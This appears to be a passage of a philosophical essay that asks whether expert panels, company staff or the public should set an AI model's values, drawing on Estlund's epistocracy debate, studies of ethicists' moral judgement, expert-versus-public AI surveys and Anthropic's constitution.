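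Estlund does offer some evidence from the history of governments that privileged some citizens. Mulligan replies that democracies have a bad history too. The United States wrongly denied the vote to black Americans, women, Native Americans and young adults, so it is probably excluding someone wrongly today, perhaps children or people with criminal convictions. He thinks this is a bad argument against democracy, but that Estlund is committed to it. The parallel is weaker than Mulligan suggests, because a history of wrongful exclusion is a reason to let more people vote, which Estlund could accept.

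Estlund also dismisses some doubts himself. If everyone learned to read, a country would lose the perspective of people who can't, and he admits that this loss could in principle outweigh the benefits of literacy. He still supposes that nobody can reasonably deny that universal literacy would be a gain, and says he isn't deriving this from any theory. He also says that if someone objects to an expert group only because it might have some unnamed fault, we would want to hear more from them, which is close to asking for evidence.

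Mulligan doesn't define the right standard, but says it shouldn't admit objections that rest on latent or conjectural traits. This seems too strict for latent traits, because a doubter can have evidence about them. Researchers can sometimes learn roughly how common a trait is in a group, or how much harm it does, without knowing which individuals have it. Racism was Estlund's example of a trait that officials can't realistically count, yet Mulligan relies on studies that estimated its effect on the 2008 election. A conjectural trait, by contrast, hasn't been named, so researchers wouldn't know what to look for.

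The religious user's position depends heavily on the standard:

| What she can point to | Estlund | Lippert-Rasmussen | Mulligan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trait in particular | Probably counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Impatience with religion, on a hunch | Counts | Counts only if she has reason to expect less of it in the public | Doesn't count |
| Impatience with religion, and a survey that found more of it in the pool | Counts | Counts | Counts if the standard allows evidence about latent traits |

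Now suppose the developer's own survey shows that the impatience is too rare in the pool to cancel the benefit of training. A critic who predicted that this trait would make these experts do worse would be wrong. Ingham and Wiens would have to accept some reason to expect the panel to judge better, unless they could point to another trait that plausibly goes along with the examination. Evidence can therefore answer both of these readings of the objection, at least in principle. It answers Estlund's only if a qualified objection has to rest on evidence. Otherwise, an objector can accept the whole survey and raise a trait it didn't cover.

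Requiring evidence for objections wouldn't necessarily help democracy. Brennan argues in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* that universal suffrage violates a right to competent government, and there is plenty of evidence that voters are ignorant. As Mulligan notes, Brennan concludes from this right that public reason can justify epistocracy but not democracy. Mulligan expects a workable standard to exclude even some objections that have empirical support and expert backing. The alternatives he sees are to accept that no government is legitimate, or to give up public reason and justify governments another way, such as by consent or results.

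Requiring evidence could also be unfair to the doubter. The religious user can't survey the people who passed the examination, because only the developer knows who they are. If her objection counted only when she had evidence, the developer could defeat it by never gathering any. A government that gave extra votes to graduates could do the same by refusing to collect statistics on them. It would be fairer to let her suspicion of a named trait count until the people who want the power have seriously tried to test it and published what they found. She would have to name the trait because otherwise they would have nothing to test.

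## What changes when the experts set an AI system's values

The religious user can't survey the people who passed the developer's examination, but she can look at research on the professions they come from. Philosophers and psychologists have tested whether ethicists judge moral cases better than other people, and pollsters have asked AI specialists and the public the same questions. But if her objection succeeds, users of an AI model, unlike Estlund's citizens, have no equal vote to fall back on.

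### What the panel would need to know

The examination covers ethics, law and the workings of AI systems, and each subject helps with different questions. A member who understands training can warn the others that a rule will have side effects. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, cite research finding that heavy use of methods for removing bias and offensive language made models worse overall and more likely to avoid sensitive topics. A panel without technical members might try to protect devout users from insult and end up with a model that won't discuss prayer.

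Ethical training is a harder case. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it, but they disagreed about what it is, and they have an obvious interest in the answer. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a study of moral judgement in traffic, takes this expertise for granted and treats professional ethicists as experts in moral reasoning whose views can inform the design of self-driving vehicles.

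The public also respects experts on some questions about AI. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers and American adults whose expertise matters in deciding whether an AI system has subjective experience, meaning that it can feel or perceive things from its own point of view. Most people in both groups gave high ratings to technical AI researchers, AI ethics researchers, and neuroscientists and psychologists. But that question is largely factual, and someone can trust a neuroscientist on whether a machine feels pain without wanting her to decide what the machine should say about God.

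In his objection, Estlund grants that competence improves judgement, and in the worked panel the improvement is 0.10. If training added nothing, the pool would average 0.42 and the public 0.54. Still without any gain from training, the two would only tie even if impatience with religion were no more common in the pool than among the public. It therefore matters a great deal whether ethical training improves moral judgement at all.

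### Whether ethicists judge cases more reliably

Researchers have no answer key for moral questions, so they test whether people judge consistently. The order in which someone reads two cases makes no difference to which action is worse, so if the order changes her judgement, something irrelevant has influenced her.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. Some pairs compared a drunk driver who kills somebody with one who does no harm. The order affected all three groups' judgments by a similar amount.

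*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested whether real specialists, or people with time to think, would do better. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 professors who specialised in ethics, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They read versions of the trolley problem, a standard puzzle about killing one person to save five. In Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In Push, someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, and in Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Each participant rated Switch and one of the other two on a seven-point scale.

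When Switch came first, 24% of participants gave Switch and Push the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Switch and Drop, the figures were 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop came first. The philosophers' shifts were not significantly smaller than other participants'.

The wording of a choice mattered even more. In one scenario a disease threatens to kill 800 people, and participants chose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, but only 32% did when the same options were described in terms of lives saved. Among the other academics the figures were 83% and 43%. The difference would be reasonable if people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", but Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that experts who know these puzzles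 should then have shown a smaller effect, and they didn't.

Half the participants were told to reflect on other versions of the case and had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. They took nearly twice as long as the others, but order and wording affected them just as much. Among the professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave both boxcar cases the same rating when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. Specialising therefore gave no visible protection against order effects, though the group of specialists was small and Schwitzgebel and Cushman warn against reading much into such comparisons.

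Value-setters also have to agree on principles. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In the 2012 study, between 46% and 62% of philosophers endorsed it, depending on the order of the cases they had just read. That result didn't reappear in 2015, but a similar one did. Of the philosophers who had read Drop, 32% said that harming someone face to face is better than harming someone less directly, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. The researchers detected no such effect in the other academics. These mixed results don't establish much, but people with practice at fitting principles to cases may be more likely to adopt a general rule because of how the cases were presented. On the developer's panel, the staff who prepare the briefings would decide which cases members read first.

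Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, ran a broader test comparing moral philosophers with laypeople, which bears more directly on whether a panel would beat the public. They tested five well-known biases. In one case, Carl can make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. The question mentioned either the five he would save or the man he would kill. This difference in wording swayed laypeople but had no significant effect on philosophers. The wording of risky choices, as in the disease scenario, swayed both groups. Across all five cases, laypeople were swayed more, but the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. In the comments under their post, Wiegmann accepted that the shark result would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests, though he would bet on another study confirming it.

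Horvath and Wiegmann also found little sign of a bias that Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) had reported in philosophers, who seemed to judge an act differently when they imagined doing it themselves. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention other work that is more favourable to philosophers. In one study, philosophers did better than others at maths puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In another, philosophy graduate students were much better at weighing arguments than groups that included schoolteachers. Gibbons considered using puzzles like the maths ones as an easy way to find fair-minded experts. If philosophers do well on these puzzles but their moral judgements still change with the wording, a developer shouldn't use the puzzles to find steady moral judges.

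None of these biases is a damaging trait in Estlund's sense. If ethicists and the public are equally prone to them, they don't reduce the panel's advantage. But the experiments do cast doubt on how large that advantage is. They don't show that there is none, because the cases were short and artificial, while a panel would have months to compare drafts and would use its ethicists as much for their knowledge of arguments as for their verdicts. Still, a developer who claims that ethical training makes people better judges of cases has only slight experimental support. Judgments can also be consistent but wrong, so even if the philosophers had clearly done better, the experiments wouldn't have shown that they know how to answer a woman who is praying to recover.

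### Where AI specialists and the public disagree

Three recent surveys each asked AI specialists and members of the public the same questions. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, polled 1,013 authors and presenters at AI conferences and 5,410 American adults for the Pew Research Center in 2024. Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in the same year. In 2025, Loakman and Lin surveyed a mostly European sample of 76 people who work on AI and 212 members of the public.

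| Share who agree | AI specialists | Public | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% | McClain and colleagues |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% | McClain and colleagues |
| I am very or extremely concerned that AI will weaken connections between people | 37% | 57% | McClain and colleagues |
| Developers should never build AI with subjective experience | 17% | 41% | Dreksler and colleagues |
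| Governments should regulate such AI now | 41% | 66% | Dreksler and colleagues |
| AI's present effect on society is negative | 46% | 83% | Loakman and Lin |
| Companies may train on public data without copyright holders' explicit consent | 31% | 4% | Loakman and Lin |

These gaps show that the groups differ, but not which of them is right. The specialists may know more about some questions. McClain and colleagues found that 62% of them, but only 33% of the public, expect AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, a prediction anyone will be able to check in twenty years. Both groups could be right about personal benefit, because each was answering about itself. AI specialists may well gain from AI while many other people lose. Estlund would count this as a difference in interests. Loakman and Lin suggest that interests may also help explain the gap over copyright, since many AI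 jobs pay very well and easier access to data can help a career.

Other differences seem to be about values. The AI researchers and the public in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues made similar forecasts of when AI might have subjective experience, but they disagreed sharply about whether anyone should build it, and no future event will settle that disagreement. The groups also agree on a good deal. For example, 55% of the public and 57% of the specialists told McClain and colleagues they want more control over how AI is used in their lives, and majorities of both worry more about too little regulation than about too much.

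Quotas would remove little of this gap. McClain and colleagues report that 74% of their specialists were men, and that 63% of the men but only 36% of the women expected AI to be good for the country. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall share would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still far above the public's 17%. Among specialists at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. A developer that chooses value-setters from its own industry is therefore choosing from the more trusting group.

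In the Pew survey, optimism about AI was 39 points more common in the qualified pool than in the public. If training added 0.09 to a pool member's chance of judging correctly, optimism would have to lower a person's chance by more than 0.23 for the pool to do worse than the public, by the rule from the worked panel. That is a large effect for an attitude that has no bearing on many of the panel's questions. It is more plausible on a question such as whether the model should encourage a lonely user to rely on it.

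The people in these surveys are also not the people who write models' values. Only 12% of the specialists Pew identified completed its survey, and 40% of those who did were students. Loakman and Lin recruited through email lists, social media and a website for finding survey participants. None of the questions in the table is about religion. The religious user can cite the surveys as evidence that AI specialists differ from the public, but not as evidence that specialists are impatient with people like her.

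### Who writes the values now

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, names five people as authors, together with several Claude models and many other contributors. According to the document, Amanda Askell wrote most of the text and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections. Askell is a philosopher and, according to *Scaling Laws*, a podcast episode about the document (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), the head of personality alignment at Anthropic. She thus helps set Claude's values as part of a job the company gave her. In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic calls the document the final authority on how Claude should be and behave, and says that any other training should be consistent with it.

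*Living constitutions* (2026) describes Anthropic's earlier constitution, from 2023, as a set of short rules picked from existing sources, including the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and rules that the AI company DeepMind wrote for its Sparrow system. This approach let Anthropic defend its choice of sources without defending each rule. But its staff still chose which rules to include, so a bias they shared could have affected the selection.

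Anthropic has also consulted people outside the company. The current constitution's acknowledgements list external reviewers, as Willison notes in *Claude's new constitution*. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited principles from about 1,000 Americans, a sample representative by age, gender, income and geography. Researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language and reasoning. This is one trial, and a test for bias measures only part of what makes a model's values good.

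| Who sets or shapes the values | Example | Form of the objection that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Staff whom the company appoints | The main authors of Claude's constitution | Whatever draws people to AI companies may also give them a shared damaging trait, whether someone can name it or not |
| Specialists whom the company consults | External reviewers of the constitution | The company picks them, they may share traits that go with their training, and they advise without deciding |
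| A sample of the public | The 2023 trial with about 1,000 Americans | Those who take part may differ from those who don't, and staff still turn their principles into a trained model |

Anthropic's list of authors does not show who writes other companies' rules. OpenAI, for example, may choose authors differently for its Model Spec, a more detailed set of rules and examples.

Another problem is that the Claude models listed as authors may share the other authors' errors. A model that learned its values from an earlier constitution has probably picked up some of that document's assumptions, so its agreement with the other authors is weak evidence that they are right. This is an inference from how the company trains the models, and a model might still detect inconsistencies that the other authors missed.

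### When there is no equal vote to return to

When Estlund's objection to a claim to extra votes succeeds, citizens go back to voting as equals. The users of an AI model have never voted on its values, so if the religious user's objection to the developer's panel succeeds, the developer will probably dissolve the panel and let its own staff choose the values.

That could leave her worse off. If all the staff have had the training but three-quarters of them share the impatience with religion, they would average 0.475, compared with the panel's 0.52. To avoid this result, she has to object to the company's control as well as to the panel. Lippert-Rasmussen's coherence requirement gives her another reason to do so, because the staff may be as biased as the panel.

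The demographic objection probably does not apply to the company. The company can say that it sets the model's values because it built the model, much as a newspaper's owner decides its editorial line, and that it never claimed to be wiser than its users. This is an inference from the structure of Estlund's argument, which he developed for governments.

The company could also appeal to consent, as Estlund's surgeon can, because users agree to its terms when they open an account. But Loakman and Lin point out that users often don't fully know what they have agreed to, because the details are obscured by legal language or appear deep in long terms and conditions. Many people whom a model affects, such as a patient whose doctor consults it, have not agreed to anything.

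Anthropic argues that publishing its constitution lets people tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended, make informed choices and give useful feedback. A religious user who dislikes what she reads can use another model. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* replies that transparency is different from legitimacy. It also rejects the defence that somebody has to decide and that Anthropic at least decides thoughtfully, because "seriousness is not a substitute for legitimacy." It holds that only democratic authorisation can make the principles that govern AI systems legitimate.

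This reply works well against a company that justifies setting an AI's values by citing its own thoughtfulness. Such a company is claiming good judgement, so Estlund can ask why that makes it boss, and a doubter can suspect a hidden bias. The reply is less effective against a company that relies only on having built the model. A critic would then have to explain why building a model that so many people depend on doesn't entitle the company to decide how it behaves.

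Democratic authorisation also needs an electorate. A state already has a list of voters, a rule for counting their votes and officials who enforce the result. The 2023 trial included only Americans, although people in many countries use Claude. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports, apparently about the same trial, that different groups among its 1,002 participants prioritised conflicting values. Somebody therefore had to decide how to combine them. The participants could not make Anthropic adopt their principles, and a little over two years later the company published a constitution written mainly by its staff.

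Citizens do have equal votes in choosing the legislators who can regulate AI companies, which may be the nearest equivalent to Estlund's default. Legislation suits some questions better than others. A law against helping people make poisons is easy to defend, but a law about how a model must talk about prayer could alarm the religious user more than the panel did, especially if most voters don't share her religion.

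*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises a similar worry about democratic control. It asks whether people should be able to set the values of the AI they use in daily life, a kind of personal alignment, because a public choice might impose morality or beliefs on a quite private exchange. If everyone could do this, each user would have the same power over her own model and none over anyone else's. Nobody would have to claim special wisdom, so personal settings could serve the same role as equal voting in Estlund's argument. This connection to Estlund is an inference that the article doesn't make.

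The religious user would gain a lot from this arrangement, because she could tell the model how to speak about her faith. The panel would keep only the questions on which one person's settings can harm somebody else. Many of those are more like the engineers' choice of a bridge, where the experts' answers are easier to check. But the boundary would be hard to draw. Suppose a father who has told his model never to recommend doctors asks it to help him pray for a sick child. Someone other than the father would have to decide whether his setting applies. The company would also write the options and choose the starting values, which many users would probably never change.

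A developer could also give value-setters less power by writing fewer rules. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes a test by the researchers who developed Constitutional AI, a method of training a model on written principles. They gave some models a detailed constitution and others a single principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. The models with the single principle behaved quite well and detected harmful content better than a model trained on people's ratings of answers, but more specific principles gave the researchers better control over particular kinds of behaviour. A panel that writes a single sentence has little to get wrong, but the model must then take its idea of what is good from the rest of its training material. The people who wrote that material would influence how the model answers the woman who is praying, though nobody chose them for that purpose.

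A company can keep control of its AI's values and still limit how it uses that control. Anthropic expects to revise its constitution and accepts that parts may come to look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, suggests that the company promise to consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about any change, and announce publicly when it overrides either of them. This would discourage careless or secret changes, but it would protect the views of Askell, the document's main author, more than those of its readers. The religious user would gain more if the developer promised to follow the decisions of a panel drawn from its users. That promise would have to be binding, by contract or by law, or the developer could withdraw the panel's power the first time it disliked a decision.
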